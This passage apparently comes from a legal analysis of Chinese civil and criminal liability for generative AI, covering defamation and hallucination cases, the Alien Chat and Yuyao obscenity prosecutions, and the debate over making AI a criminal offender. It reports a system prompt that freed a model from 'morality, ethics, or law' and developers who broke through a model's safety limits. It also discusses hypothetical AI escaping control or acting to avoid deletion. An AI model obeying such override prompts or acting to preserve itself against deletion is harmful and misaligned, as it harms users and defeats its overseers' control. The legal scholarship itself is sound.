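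Cheng's comment on the Hangzhou case is harder to reconcile with the article. In the comment, Cheng describes the duty to prevent legally prohibited content as a duty of result, so producing such content proves fault. In the article, Cheng treats the provider's statutory duties as duties to take proper steps, which a provider can meet and still produce a falsehood. Article 4 of the Interim Measures forbids violations of other people's reputation. If that makes defamation prohibited content, the comment comes close to making providers strictly liable for it. The position in Cheng's article is more easily reconciled with fault liability.

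### An apology or a correction

Li won an apology but no money. In *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, Xu Wei (2025) argues that awards should generally be low, because the provider is usually only negligent and an answer in a private chat reaches few people. Xu would also normally exclude compensation for mental harm, and would not make the provider pay for damage caused when others spread the output.

Xu prefers corrections to apologies. The provider would send a clarification to the users who had received the false answer, or publish one on a dedicated page. This would have helped Li more than a letter of apology, since he already knew he had never been to prison. Providers could identify the affected users from their own logs, although a correction might remind readers of an accusation they had forgotten.

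The Nanjing court's leniency is harder to defend on the ground that the technology was new, because newness is a reason to doubt that Baidu was careless, and the court had found that it was. In the Legal Daily article, Chen Kun of Nanjing University praises the judgment for giving companies room to make mistakes and improve. Li bore the burden of that leniency, spending about two years on complaints and litigation.

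### Users who publish what a model writes

In March 2026 the Beijing Internet Court decided a case against a user, which China Daily reported that July in *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026). After a livestreaming host died, the user asked an AI tool for a video script about the death that encouraged people to look after their health. He then asked it to add material from online reports, and recorded the result. The video claimed that the host had worked 15 hours a day and that his team had pressed him to stream when his doctor wanted him to rest.

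The host's agency sued the user for 30,000 yuan. He submitted a screen recording to prove that AI had written the script from published articles. According to the Beijing Internet Court's *AI生成不是免责事由！* (2026), this did not excuse him, because anyone who publishes AI output must make the necessary checks and he had neither named nor examined the sources. Viewers had already criticised the agency in the comments. The court ordered an apology and some compensation, but its summary does not give the amount.

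The Guangzhou Internet Court ruled on a more deliberate case, described in 羊城派's *依法惩治“按键伤企”！* (2026). A man surnamed Cao, who ran a finance account, gave a chatbot a 1,700-character document about an executive's alleged crimes and asked for an article of at least 10,000 characters. After seven rounds, the chatbot had produced more than 15,000 characters, including invented details of how the executive had obtained permits and of false profits at the company. About 11,000 people read the article. The court held Cao liable because he had supplied false material, used leading prompts, checked nothing and left off the AI label.

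The agency and the company sued the person who published the text, not the provider of the model. This is usually sensible, because the publisher caused most of the harm and could have prevented it by checking. A provider could still be liable alongside the user. If the agency had shown that the tool invented the 15-hour days while presenting them as a summary of news reports, Cheng's test would point to negligence by the provider as well.

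### What separates the outcomes

| Case | Subject of the falsehood | Who could see it | Harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou | A college campus | The user who asked | None proved | Provider not liable |
| Nanjing | A lawyer's criminal record | Anyone searching for him | Damaged reputation | Provider apologises, pays nothing |
| Beijing | A dead host's agency | Viewers of the user's video | Damaged reputation | User apologises and pays |
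| Guangzhou | A listed company | About 11,000 readers | Damaged reputation | User apologises and pays |

The two provider cases differ most clearly in who was harmed. Liang had accepted the user agreement, seen the warnings and checked the college's website. Li had no such chance to protect himself, because a notice to check the answer is addressed to the reader, and his problem was what readers might believe about him. A potential client who sees a conviction beside his photograph will probably choose another lawyer without checking. A disclaimer should therefore count for very little against someone whom the output defames.

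The cases also differ in whether the company had notice, although the Nanjing court's reported reasoning does not rely on this. Li had written to Baidu's lawyers three days before he recorded the false answer, so the company already knew that its service was linking him with crimes. Liang had corrected only the chatbot, which did not give the company notice, and its employees may never have read his messages.

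Repetition strengthens a claim when it shows that the provider failed to fix a known fault. The Hangzhou chatbot repeated its error within a single conversation, to a man who already knew the truth. Li, by contrast, presented evidence that damaging search suggestions returned after Baidu had reported dealing with them. A provider that has received one valid complaint about an invented conviction should also test related questions, because the next user will probably word the question differently.

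Some false statements are predictably worse than others. Zhang Linghan, Fang Huiying and others quoted by Legal Daily propose lighter checks for entertainment news and strict ones for claims about crime. A system would have to consult an authoritative database or several independent sources before it linked a named person with an offence. This seems a reasonable duty even before anyone complains, since it covers a narrow class of answers and a provider that cannot meet it can leave the question unanswered.

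### Disclaimers in medicine, law and finance

The Hangzhou court required more than a general disclaimer for professional questions that affect someone's personal safety or property. In those cases, the provider must give a conspicuous warning at the appropriate point in the conversation. According to the CTILS commentary, services that specialise in healthcare, psychological counselling or emotional companionship must also meet higher technical standards and provide special safeguards.

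A warning works best if the user can easily check the answer and has time to do so. Liang could check the chatbot's answer with one visit to a college website. A parent who asks a chatbot at two in the morning how much fever medicine to give a baby needs the correct dose and may not be able to see a doctor until the clinic opens. If the chatbot gives ten times the safe dose, a line about consulting a professional should not excuse a provider that could have taken the correct dose from the official leaflet.

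A wrong answer to a legal question can cause a purely financial loss like the one Liang alleged, but one that the user can prove. The general time limit for civil claims in China is three years. Suppose a chatbot tells a builder that it is five, and he waits four years before suing a client for 80,000 yuan. The client invokes the time limit and the builder loses. He can prove both his loss and its cause, so the result depends on whether the provider took enough care. Looking up one article of the Civil Code is well within the common techniques that the Hangzhou court expected providers to use, and the question plainly concerned money. He should recover something, though a judge could reduce the damages under Article 1173 of the Civil Code because he relied on the answer without checking it.

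In finance, a disclaimer should carry more weight when the chatbot makes a forecast, such as next month's share price, than when it misstates a checkable fact, such as whether a savings product guarantees the original sum. No provider can know future share prices, and users should know this.

If courts ignored disclaimers, providers would probably refuse most medical and legal questions, and people who cannot easily reach a doctor or afford a lawyer would lose the most. The better rule is to count a clear, timely warning as one precaution among several. The warning can reduce the damages a careless user recovers, but it should not replace testing or the use of reliable sources.

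The lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons leave open what further safeguards a provider owes when a hallucination leads to mental harm or death, especially among children, older people and those in mental distress. The crisis duties in the Human-like Interaction Measures have since partly answered this question for companion apps. Those Measures may not cover a general chatbot that gives a distressed user false information about a drug, and a court would then have to determine the provider's duty under the ordinary rules on fault.

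## When does a provider or its staff commit a crime?

A provider whose carelessness leads to a wrong answer may owe damages but has seldom committed a crime. Under Articles 14 and 15 of the Criminal Law, most offences require intention, and courts can punish negligence only where the statute provides for it. Intention includes knowing that an act will cause harm and letting that harm happen. A criminal case against a provider therefore depends mainly on what people inside the company knew.

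Breaching a departmental rule such as the Interim Measures is not itself a crime, but a court can treat the breach as evidence of what a defendant knew.

### How courts convict a company and its staff

Under Article 30 of the Criminal Law, a company or other organisation (a "unit") can commit only those offences for which the statute provides unit liability. Under Article 31, the court normally fines the unit and sentences the managers and other staff who were directly responsible.

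To convict a company, prosecutors have to show that the crime was the company's own act, which usually means that its management decided on it for the company's benefit. An engineer who secretly sells access to fraudsters and keeps the money commits the crime alone. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2001 guidance on financial crimes, most employees who played a small part on a superior's orders are not held criminally responsible. By that standard, a manager who orders the removal of a model's filters is more likely to be held responsible than a programmer who changes one setting on instruction.

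Setting up a company gives its founders little protection from criminal liability. Under a 1999 judicial interpretation, if a company exists mainly to commit crimes, courts disregard the company and punish the individuals directly. Some offences, such as fraud and homicide, have no unit liability. For these, a 2014 interpretation by the NPC Standing Committee lets prosecutors charge whoever organised, planned or carried out the act.

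### Refusing to obey an official order

Article 286-1 punishes a network service provider that neglects its security duties and then refuses an order to correct this. The refusal must also have a serious result, such as the wide spread of illegal information or a damaging leak of user data. The maximum sentence is three years, and a unit, such as a company, can commit the offence.

This offence is fair to providers because they receive a warning first. Under a 2019 judicial interpretation, the order must be in writing, and judges must consider whether its demands were clear and whether the company could meet them. A company that retrains its model and adds filters has not refused to comply, even if it still cannot stop every banned answer.

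The other elements fit chatbots less well. The neglected duty must come from a statute or a State Council regulation, so a duty found only in the Interim Measures is not enough. The main statutory duty to remove banned content concerns what users publish. The interpretation's measures of spread, such as 50,000 clicks, also suit public posts. If a chatbot gives 2,000 people the same dangerous answer in private, it is debatable whether the answer has "spread".

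Yuan Bin and Xue Liming conclude in *生成式人工智能的刑法规制问题研究* (Hebei Law Science, 2024) that Article 286-1 cannot apply to generative AI providers. That seems too broad. They are right about a provider that has received no order, but any company that ignores a lawful order to secure its users' data commits the offence, including a generative AI provider.

### Assisting online crime

Article 287-2 covers anyone who knows that others are using information networks to commit crimes and gives them technical support, advertising or payment services, if the circumstances are serious. The maximum sentence is again three years. Shi's *Criminal Regulation of AI Crimes* examines this offence as a response to AI-driven fraud, deepfakes and data theft.

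Access to a model could plausibly count as technical support. Knowledge is harder to prove because the provider of a general chatbot rarely knows what a particular user intends. The 2019 interpretation helps prosecutors by listing facts from which a court may infer knowledge, unless there is evidence to the contrary. These facts include ignoring a report from the public, charging an abnormal price, and supplying a tool made specifically for crime.

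Yuan and Xue also rule out this offence for providers. Their view fits a chatbot that millions use for homework and letters, but not a service that advertises unfiltered scripts for telephone fraud.

### Supplying tools for intrusion

Article 285(3) punishes anyone who supplies programs made specially to break into or take control of computer systems, and anyone who supplies any other program knowing that the recipient will use it for that purpose. The maximum sentence is seven years.

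A general model is not a tool specially made for attacks just because it can write attack code, so its provider commits the offence only if it knows of the user's plan. A seller who strips the safeguards from an open-source model, trains it on malicious code and markets it to hackers is much closer to supplying a specially made tool. Because the offence depends on what a company has built and how it sells it, few general providers are at risk.

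### Fabricating false information

Chinese law has several false-information offences, each limited to particular subjects. Article 291-1 covers invented terrorist threats, dangers, epidemics, disasters and police incidents. Other offences cover false information about the securities market and attacks on a business's reputation. For the last four subjects in Article 291-1, the offender must either fabricate and spread the information or spread it knowing that it is false, and must seriously disrupt public order.

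Suppose a user innocently asks a chatbot for local news and its answer falsely reports a dam failure. The user believes the answer and posts it, and thousands of people leave their homes. The user did not knowingly spread a falsehood, and nobody at the provider made up the story. The model generated it, but a model cannot be a criminal subject.

Yang Jianmin (2025), in *生成式人工智能对虚假信息犯罪制裁体系的挑战及其应对*, argues that the existing offences cannot fill this gap. Yang would apply other branches of law first and use criminal law only as a last resort. Yang also proposes requiring providers to label their output with watermarks and making it a crime, within limits, to remove the watermarks.

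Yang's order of priorities is sensible, because correcting the dam rumour and repairing the system are more appropriate than a prison sentence. The new offence should cover removing a label only when the removal is meant to deceive and causes serious harm, because labels can also disappear by accident. It would still not cover a user who did not know the story was false.

### Obscene material and the Alien Chat case

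Article 363 punishes producing, copying, publishing, selling or disseminating obscene material for profit. The penalty is up to three years in prison in ordinary cases, three to ten years in serious ones, and ten years to life in the most serious. Article 367 defines obscene material as items that explicitly depict sexual acts or blatantly promote pornography, with exceptions for science and art. Unlike the offence in Article 286-1, the Article 363 offence does not require an official warning.

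Prosecutors used it against two people behind Alien Chat, a companion app from Shanghai. The press calls them by the pseudonyms Wang and Li. They launched the app in 2023 on top of a foreign language model, without a security assessment or filing. By April 2024, when a user's report led to their arrest, the app had about 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 paid. *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026) puts the membership fees at more than 3.63 million yuan.

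The evidence centred on the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before any user types. *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang Yushuo, 2026) reports that the defendants' prompts allowed explicit sexual content and stated that the model "can be unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". The app reviewed its characters' backgrounds but did not effectively check what users and the model wrote. It also ranked popular characters and rewarded the users who created them.

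Investigators took a random sample of 150 paying users and 12,495 passages of their chats. They classed 3,618 passages (29%) as obscene, and these came from the chats of 141 of the 150 users. The sample supports the finding that sexual chat was central to the paid service, but it does not cover the much larger number of non-paying users.

In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court sentenced Wang to four years and Li to 18 months. Both appealed. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court held hearings in January and May 2026, and on 3 December it upheld both sentences but changed the name of the offence.

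That change was the last of several. Beijing News reports how the authorities described the conduct at each stage:

| Stage | Offence |
|---|---|
| Police open the case | Illegal use of information networks |
| Police detain Wang | Producing obscene material for profit |
| Prosecutors approve Wang's arrest | Producing and disseminating obscene material for profit; illegal use of information networks |
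| Police send the case to prosecutors | Producing obscene material for profit; illegal use of information networks |
| Prosecutors bring charges | Disseminating obscene material for profit |
| Trial court, September 2025 | Producing obscene material for profit |
| Appeal court, December 2026 | Producing and disseminating obscene material for profit |

The choice of offence affected the sentence. Illegal use of information networks, under Article 287-1, covers acts such as setting up a website or chat group for illegal activity. Its maximum sentence is three years, so Wang could not have received four years for it. A court used the same article to convict the man who sold a package for making fake nudes of real women.

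### Is a private chat obscene "material"?

Wang's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, told the South China Morning Post that the chats were one-on-one, that nobody had shared them, and that users had steered them towards sex (*Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*, 2026). Zhou asked whom they had harmed.

The privacy of the chats is a better defence than their written form. The offence protects public order and morals, and a person who writes erotic stories for their own use commits no crime. The written form is not a strong defence because a 2004 judicial interpretation already treats electronic articles and text messages as possible obscene material.

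The trial court accepted that the chats had not been disseminated in the usual way, but it found serious social harm, based on the quantity of chats, the number of members and the income. Lawyers who support the conviction make a similar argument. Xu Hao, of the Beijing law firm Jingsh, told Cao that although each chat may look private, the model and the platform behind it are open to the public.

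This argument is convincing about the business as a whole, since the app sold sexual chat to anyone who paid, but less convincing about any single conversation. The appeal court made the question harder by adding "disseminating", because each user received a different text that nobody else saw. Selling one pornographic film to a thousand customers is clearly dissemination, whereas writing a different text for each customer is closer to producing material to order. The appeal court could have reasoned that delivering obscene text to thousands of paying strangers is enough, but its reasons are not yet public.

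### Whose act produces the text?

Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, argued that developers supply a tool and at most help users generate pornography. Yan found it questionable to punish the developers for helping if the users have committed no crime.

The trial court answered that the defendants were producers in their own right. It cited the content producer responsibility in the Interim Measures and found that the defendants' technical changes had played a decisive role. Their control over the output is a stronger ground than the citation, because a ministry's rule allocates duties between companies and regulators and cannot define a term in the Criminal Law. It also responds to Yan's objection. The app's users did not act for profit, so their innocence under Article 363 does not extend to the defendants, who did.

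A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, developed the argument about control in a second case, which Legal Daily reported in *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026). A former programmer surnamed Zheng, who had worked at a large games company, and five others broke through a model's safety limits and sold sexual chats and images on a foreign platform from January 2025. Users chose characters and typed requests, but the court held that they acted within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had real control over the output. It convicted all six of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced them to terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and nobody appealed.

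The control test separates both cases from that of a general chatbot. If a user manages to trick a chatbot with working filters into writing pornography, the provider neither designed the service for that result nor wanted it. A provider that discovers the trick and leaves it available because it attracts subscribers would be much closer to Zheng.

Causation was harder to prove in Alien Chat. Zhou said that the foreign models were prone to sexual answers anyway and that Wang had edited the prompt to make the characters livelier. He asked for experiments to test whether the same prompts would necessarily produce obscene text. That test is too strict, because a model's answers vary. It would have been more useful to compare how often the model wrote obscene text with and without Wang's changes. The trial court did find that the model would not have produced such text continuously without the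 repeated changes.

### How many pictures make a serious crime?

The 2004 interpretation sets thresholds for obscene electronic material. Prosecutors can bring a case if it involves at least 200 pictures or articles, or at least 10,000 yuan in fees. Five times either figure makes the case serious, and 25 times makes it especially serious. A generative AI service can quickly pass these thresholds.

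Zheng's service produced more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones. Experts examined 12,500 of the still images and found over 9,000 obscene. The threshold for an especially serious case, which carries at least ten years in prison, is 5,000. The court nevertheless treated the case only as serious. The income of about 170,000 yuan would also have put it in that category, which covers 50,000 to 250,000 yuan. Judge Zhu Zhanglin explained that courts should discount totals that the technology inflates and should distinguish public distribution from closed, on-demand use.

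The same leniency may explain Wang's four-year sentence, which is heavy for a start-up founder but light for the amount of money involved. If the court had counted all the membership fees as illegal income, the total would have been over 14 times the highest threshold. A new interpretation for generated content would be better than leaving each court to decide how much to discount.

Zhou thought the authorities should have started with a warning or an order to correct. That would be the right response to a company whose filters are merely poor, and Article 286-1 already provides for it. Zhou's argument is weaker for people whose own prompts invited the content.

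### Should negligence be a crime?

After rejecting the three existing offences, Yuan and Xue propose holding providers criminally liable for negligence under the "new negligence theory", which Japanese scholars developed. Older theory focuses on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, while the new theory focuses on whether the defendant took the measures that a person in that position should take to avoid it. The new theory suits AI companies because they can foresee that some users will commit fraud, but not which ones. A provider that took reasonable precautions would be innocent even though the risk was foreseeable.

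Yuan and Xue accept that the legislature would have to write the basis for this liability into law. Chinese law punishes some negligence, such as negligence that causes death or serious injury, but it has no offence of negligently helping a fraudster. Unless the law listed the required measures, such an offence could also send engineers to prison for judgements that experts dispute. Civil liability already covers careless design, so a negligence offence would be easier to defend if it applied only to deaths and serious injuries.

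In Chinese law, people can commit some crimes by failing to act if they had a duty to act and were able to. Huang Chenchen (2020), in *论人工智能缺陷产品生产者的刑事责任*, argues that makers of physical AI products such as self-driving cars still have this duty after the sale because they control the products through a central server. According to Huang, a maker that discovers a defect must warn users, switch off the faulty function remotely and repair it.

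The argument is even stronger for a cloud chatbot, because the provider runs every answer on its own machines. Suppose the staff of the chatbot that recommended a poisonous mushroom learn of the error but leave it in place for three weeks, and a second user dies. The managers who could have blocked the answer might face a charge of causing death by negligence, or a more serious charge if they knew that people would probably eat the mushroom. A developer has no such control over an open-weight model running on a stranger's computer, so it should not have the same duty.

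Huang would excuse the maker if nobody could have found the defect at the time, if a user or hacker altered the system, or if a user ignored a clear warning. Hacking would not excuse a maker that had neglected basic protection. These defences apply well to chatbots.

Two other parts of the theory go too far. Huang would require producers to update their systems whenever the technology improves, even if they know of no defect, which could make an ordinary business delay a crime. Huang would also borrow a rule from pollution cases, under which a high statistical probability can prove causation when science cannot explain the mechanism. Statistics can show that a model often gives lethal advice, but a criminal court must still find that the advice caused a particular death.

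### What the Supreme People's Court says about crime

The Supreme Court Opinions deal with crime only in general terms. Liu Yan reports that Articles 17 to 20 cover both court procedure and the punishment of offences. According to Liu Xinyuan, the crimes the Opinions name include fraud, insult, defamation, violations of personal information, and causing harm by evading the monitoring in a driver-assistance system. The Opinions also cover people who use AI to fabricate evidence or bring sham lawsuits.

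Zhou Jiahai, of the court's research office, said courts should severely punish those who deliberately use AI to endanger national security, violate citizens' rights or disrupt public order. Zhou added that courts should treat innovative conduct in developing and applying AI with caution, and follow the principles that only the law can define a crime and that the punishment must fit it.

The word "deliberately" favours the scholars who want criminal law to be a last resort, and gives no support to a general negligence offence. But most of the named crimes are ones that users commit, and the Opinions do not settle how much a provider must know about them. The line about innovation would not have helped Wang much, because a court can describe rewriting a prompt to permit explicit sex as deliberate misuse.

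### A fraudster with a chatbot

A man named Gao pays 100 yuan a month for a general AI service, which he uses to write scripts and clone voices. He phones three pensioners, poses as their grandsons, and takes 600,000 yuan. Gao has committed fraud, and the amount carries a sentence of ten years to life. Zhang Futian (2025), in *The Dilemma and Solutions in Applying Criminal Law to Generative AI Fraud*, argues that the AI cannot be the principal offender because it has no consciousness. The provider's criminal liability depends on what its staff knew.

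| What the provider knew | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Nothing about Gao, and it had ordinary safeguards | No crime |
| That some fraudsters probably use the service | Probably no crime |
| That a bank had reported Gao's account, and staff read the report and did nothing | Possibly assisting online crime |
| That the regulator had ordered it to secure the voice tool, and managers refused | Possibly refusing to perform security duties |
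| Gao's plan, and staff helped for a share of the money | Fraud, as Gao's accomplices |

Knowing that some customers are fraudsters is probably not enough, because every bank and telephone company knows that too. But a court may infer knowledge from a failure to act on a complaint, such as the bank's report. Prosecutors would still have to show serious circumstances. Under the 2019 interpretation, these include helping three or more offenders, earning at least 10,000 yuan from the help, or contributing to a crime with serious consequences. Gao is one customer and has paid a few hundred yuan, so the case would depend on whether the pensioners' losses were serious enough. If staff had ignored reports about three fraudsters, that number alone would be enough to show serious circumstances.

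If managers refused the regulator's order, prosecutors would have to show that the order had a basis in a statute or State Council regulation and that a serious result followed. Gao's private calls fit poorly with the wording on widely spread information, so prosecutors would probably have to rely on the Article's residual clause for "other serious circumstances".

Suppose instead that the bank's report sat unread among thousands of others because the company employed one person to handle them. Nobody at the company knew about Gao, so it has probably not assisted his crime, although it was clearly careless. Under Yuan and Xue's theory this would be the strongest case for punishment, since a provider should not benefit from making sure that nobody reads the complaints it receives. Under present law, the pensioners can still sue for damages, and the regulator can order the company to hire more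 staff. If the company refuses, the gap in Article 287-2 matters less, because its managers can no longer claim that they did not know.

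## Why do many Chinese criminal-law scholars refuse to treat AI as an offender?

When a model causes serious harm, prosecutors may find that nobody at the company intended it or knew about it. Since about 2017, Chinese criminal lawyers have debated whether the legislature should ever make AI itself a possible offender. Current law recognises only people and organisations as offenders, so this would mean adding a third kind.

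### What an offender must be capable of

An offender must be able to recognise the nature and consequences of an act and to control whether to do it. The Criminal Law generally assumes that people can do this from the age of 16, or younger for some grave crimes. Article 18 excuses people who lacked this capacity because of mental illness when they acted. The offender must also have acted intentionally or negligently. Many scholars add that an offender must be able to experience punishment as a loss and understand the reason for it.

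Suppose a man in a psychotic state stabs his neighbour, believing the neighbour is a wolf. He is dangerous but not guilty, because he did not know that he was attacking a person. A court can order compulsory treatment but cannot sentence him. An AI system could likewise be dangerous without being guilty.

Liu Renwen (2020), in *知的エージェントをめぐる刑事上のリスク及びその責任帰属*, a paper on the criminal risks of intelligent agents, argues that recognition in this sense is social, meaning that an offender has to understand what a rule means to other people. A dog can tell meat from bread and can hold back from eating the meat, but it does not know that taking it would be theft. Liu also considers the capacity to recognise and control one's conduct necessary but not sufficient for criminal responsibility.

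### Liu Xianquan's case for a machine offender

Liu Xianquan, a criminal-law professor in Shanghai, has defended the idea of an AI offender since at least 2018. In a fuller version of the argument, *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷* (2019), published in Chinese and then in Japanese translation, he argues that whoever makes a decision should be responsible for it. A cash machine only carries out its code. "Weak" AI learns from data but still serves the purposes of its makers and users, so they are responsible for what it does. "Strong" AI, which he does not think exists yet, would decide and act on its own consciousness and will. If such a system killed someone against the wishes of everyone involved in making and using it, convicting those people would punish them for a decision they did not make.

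This is the best argument on his side because it relies on the same principle of guilt that his opponents defend. He also compares writing ethical rules into a machine with teaching them to a child, since nobody is born knowing them. This comparison weakens the objection that a machine's values cannot be its own because somebody else put them there. His figures are less helpful because he does not explain how he arrived at them. He puts the "human" part of a cash machine at 10–30%, of weak AI at 50–70% and of strong AI at 90% or more.

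Critics say no existing penalty fits a machine. Liu Xianquan replies that lawmakers first decide what is a crime and then design the penalties. China's 1979 Criminal Law did not punish organisations, partly because nobody can imprison a company. The 1997 revision did, and it provided penalties that suited them. For strong AI without a body, Liu proposes deleting the data it used for the crime, altering its program to limit its learning, or deleting the program, which he likens to execution. For robots, he says courts could order confinement, re-education or destruction.

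He also argues that lawyers should prepare for strong AI as a precaution, because they lose little if it never arrives, but legislation may come too late if it arrives before they have prepared. Liu Yanhong (2019), in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判*, an attack on fashionable AI scholarship, finds this paradoxical because a being more intelligent than humans and free to act would have no reason to accept the rules that today's lawyers had written for it.

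### Could ChatGPT have free will?

In *生成式人工智能的发展与刑事责任能力的生成* (2024), Liu Xianquan extended the argument to generative AI. He still classed ChatGPT as weak AI, but argued that the lack of a human body, life or a brain does not by itself rule out criminal responsibility, and neither does the poor fit of existing penalties. He wrote that systems like ChatGPT may be subject to both natural and moral laws, as humans are. One could therefore presume that they may have free will, which he regards as the most essential condition for responsibility.

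The idea comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that people belong to nature, where causes determine events, but can also act on a moral law that their own reason sets. Liu Xianquan's points about bodies and brains are persuasive, since a being without either might still recognise and control its conduct. His next step is much weaker because it presumes an answer to the question the two sides dispute, which is whether a language model follows a moral law or only produces text that agrees with one. It is also unclear how a system could have free will and remain weak AI, which he earlier defined as having no will of its own. His 2025 article on privacy, *人工智能时代公民隐私权的刑法保护*, still places generative AI in the era of weak AI.

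The line between weak and strong AI is also hard to apply to language models. Liu Xianquan would hold a machine responsible when it acts outside the program that people designed for it. That test suits a robot with a fixed list of instructions, but a language model's answers result from training, and nobody writes them individually. If every unforeseen answer fell outside the program, Baidu's AI would be responsible for falsely saying that a Nanjing lawyer had been sentenced to prison. If everything the trained model produced fell inside the program, no AI could ever be held responsible. Wu Yisen (2025), in *人工智能犯罪归责的行为主体论路径*, similarly argues that supporters cannot determine when their theory would begin to apply.

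### Arguments from the limits of machines

Ye Liangfang of Zhejiang University wrote the most complete rejection of AI as an offender, *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* (2019). Ye complains that most opponents only show that current AI lacks the capacity to be an offender, while supporters are talking about future AI. Ye argues that no AI will ever be a suitable offender, because it will always lack some part of human cognition, consciousness or emotion.

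On cognition, Ye argues that AI succeeds only within single fields. The chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo won by calculating over huge amounts of data, and Ye does not consider this intelligence. Ye adds that machines lack common sense. A three-year-old knows that moving a toy block changes its position but not its colour, whereas a programmer would have to list everything that stays the same for a machine. Each kind of everyday knowledge would need its own database, and the combinations would soon become unmanageable. Ye concludes that machines can copy old knowledge but cannot produce new knowledge.

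Progress in AI has badly weakened this argument. General models have absorbed much everyday knowledge from text, without a separate database for each topic, and one model can draft a contract, translate it and write software. Ma Jun's *科技观察* (2026), in the Global Times, describes agents that perceive their surroundings, plan, decide and carry out tasks. In February 2026, users could tell the Qwen app to order milk tea for them. The claim about new knowledge was doubtful even in 2019, because AlphaGo Zero had already learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. However, Ye does not really need the argument, since the article that makes it also accepts that AI may one day match or surpass people at recognising the nature of an act.

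Ye mainly argues that AI will never have any capacity for control. Ye reasons that control requires a will, a will requires consciousness, and engineers can neither install consciousness in a machine nor expect it to develop there. Ye's example is a driverless car, which does not move until a person starts it. The example was never strong, because an employee also starts work on someone else's instructions and is still responsible for crimes committed on the job. AI agents that work through long tasks without step-by-step instructions have made it weaker.

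Better performance does not prove or disprove that a machine is conscious. But Ye also says that scientists know very little about how consciousness arises. If so, Ye has good reason to doubt that a given machine is conscious, but not to be certain that no machine ever could be.

Zhen Hang (2024), in *人工智能刑法"主体性"否定*, thinks that criminal lawyers will argue in circles unless they turn to cognitive science. Zhen argues that AI only simulates the lower levels of human cognition. Opponents of AI personhood also use John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook to answer written questions in Chinese, and readers outside wrongly believe that the person understands Chinese. Searle's argument applies to any system that only manipulates symbols, however fluent its answers. Some philosophers reply that the whole system might understand even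 if the person inside does not.

Criminal courts infer what defendants understood from what they said and did. A judge who used the same method on a fluent machine might well find that it had recognised the nature of its act, so opponents of treating AI as an offender need to explain why behaviour is good evidence of understanding in people but not in machines. Probably the best reason available is that machines learn from human writing and so can imitate signs of understanding.

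### Arguments from what a person is

Feng Wenjie and Li Yongsheng (2020), in *AI刑事责任主体否定论的法理与哲理证成*, begin with the meaning of "human". They accuse those who would treat AI as an offender of holding a mechanical view of people. They argue that humans are the measure of all things, and that even strong AI would be an electrically powered product under human control, which people should use as a tool for their own free and full development.

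The idea that criminal law exists to order relations among people does not depend on how capable machines become, but the phrase "under human control" does, because it assumes that control will last. Supporters of treating AI as an offender ask what the law should do if control fails, and Feng and Li cannot answer by assuming that it won't. Their premise that criminal law concerns only people will also fail to convince anyone who does not already share it. If a machine understood a rule and chose to break it, a supporter could fairly ask why not being human should exempt it from criminal liability.

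Li Ling, Bai Shuoyang and Xiong Siqi, philosophers at Fudan University, reach the same conclusion from Kant in *生成式人工智能主体资质的本体论辨析* (2025). They argue that a person has dignity and can bear responsibility because he or she follows a self-imposed moral law. People create AI for human purposes, so it has only the value of a tool, and they think this would remain true even if it became self-aware. But Kant grounds dignity in reason and extends it to every rational being. Their argument therefore works against today's chatbots if these only follow patterns in data, but it would be much harder to maintain against a machine that could really reason about morality.

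### Would punishing a machine achieve anything?

Liu Yanhong argues that the punishments proposed for AI, which are deleting data, replacing programs and scrapping devices, are repairs. Service centres do all of these every day and judge them only by whether they work. A criminal penalty must also condemn the offender and cause suffering. Liu Yanhong writes that AI ranks below an ant in this respect, because an ant at least has a sense of touch.

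Ye bases the point about deterrence on Jeremy Bentham and the German jurist Feuerbach, who held that the pain of punishment must outweigh the pleasure a person expects from the crime. A machine feels neither pain nor pleasure. Some supporters of punishing AI reply that the law can choose its subjects freely, as when a church court in Autun, France, tried rats in 1522 for eating the barley crop. Ye answers that such trials rightly disappeared, because they could not teach the rats anything or deter other animals.

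Liu Renwen asks why the designers did not alter the program earlier if altering it prevents crime, and who could carry out the sentence if strong AI had escaped human control.

The argument that AI cannot be punished because it feels no pain is the less convincing part of this case. A system that planned ahead to keep itself running might avoid conduct that would get it deleted, even if it felt nothing. Courts also fine companies, which feel no pain.

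A better objection is that a trial would be unnecessary, because engineers can retrain or delete a model without convicting it first. A trial would add only public condemnation, and opponents doubt that condemning a machine would comfort victims. This objection holds however intelligent the model becomes, as long as people can still change it or switch it off.

AI's lack of a distinct identity also makes it hard to treat as an offender. Chen Simin and Cai Chang (2024) observe in *论人工智能民事主体资格之否定*, a civil-law article, that AI can be copied and lacks individuality. If a court deleted one copy of a model, thousands of identical copies would keep running. If it deleted every copy because of what one had done in one conversation, it would destroy a service that millions of people used lawfully.

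### The comparison with companies

A company can be a criminal subject even though it has no body or feelings. Liu Xianquan thinks strong AI would have a better claim to that status, because it would have a single will of its own, like a person, while a company has only the combined will of its members.

Opponents answer that a company's will is human will because its managers meet, decide and act in its name. Ye says that fining a company works as punishment because the loss falls on shareholders, who then have a reason to improve its management.

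Liu Renwen gives three differences between a company and an AI agent. Civil and commercial law already recognise companies but not AI, people form a company's will, and a company can keep the proceeds of its crime while an AI agent can own nothing. The legislature could remove the first and third differences by giving AI legal status and letting it own property, but the difference about human will would remain.

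That difference leaves supporters with a dilemma. If people are behind the AI's decision, as they are behind a company's, the court can punish those people. If nobody is, the reason for punishing companies does not apply to the AI. The law's treatment of companies shows that the legislature can create a new criminal subject, but not that doing so would be useful when no human would feel the penalty.

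### Would makers escape blame?

Li Ling and colleagues worry that giving AI legal status would let makers and users lawfully pass on responsibility. They cite a death during surgery with the da Vinci robot that investigators attributed mainly to the surgeon's errors. In such cases, they say, the operator blames the machine, the manufacturer blames the limits of the technology, and neither accepts responsibility to the victim's family.

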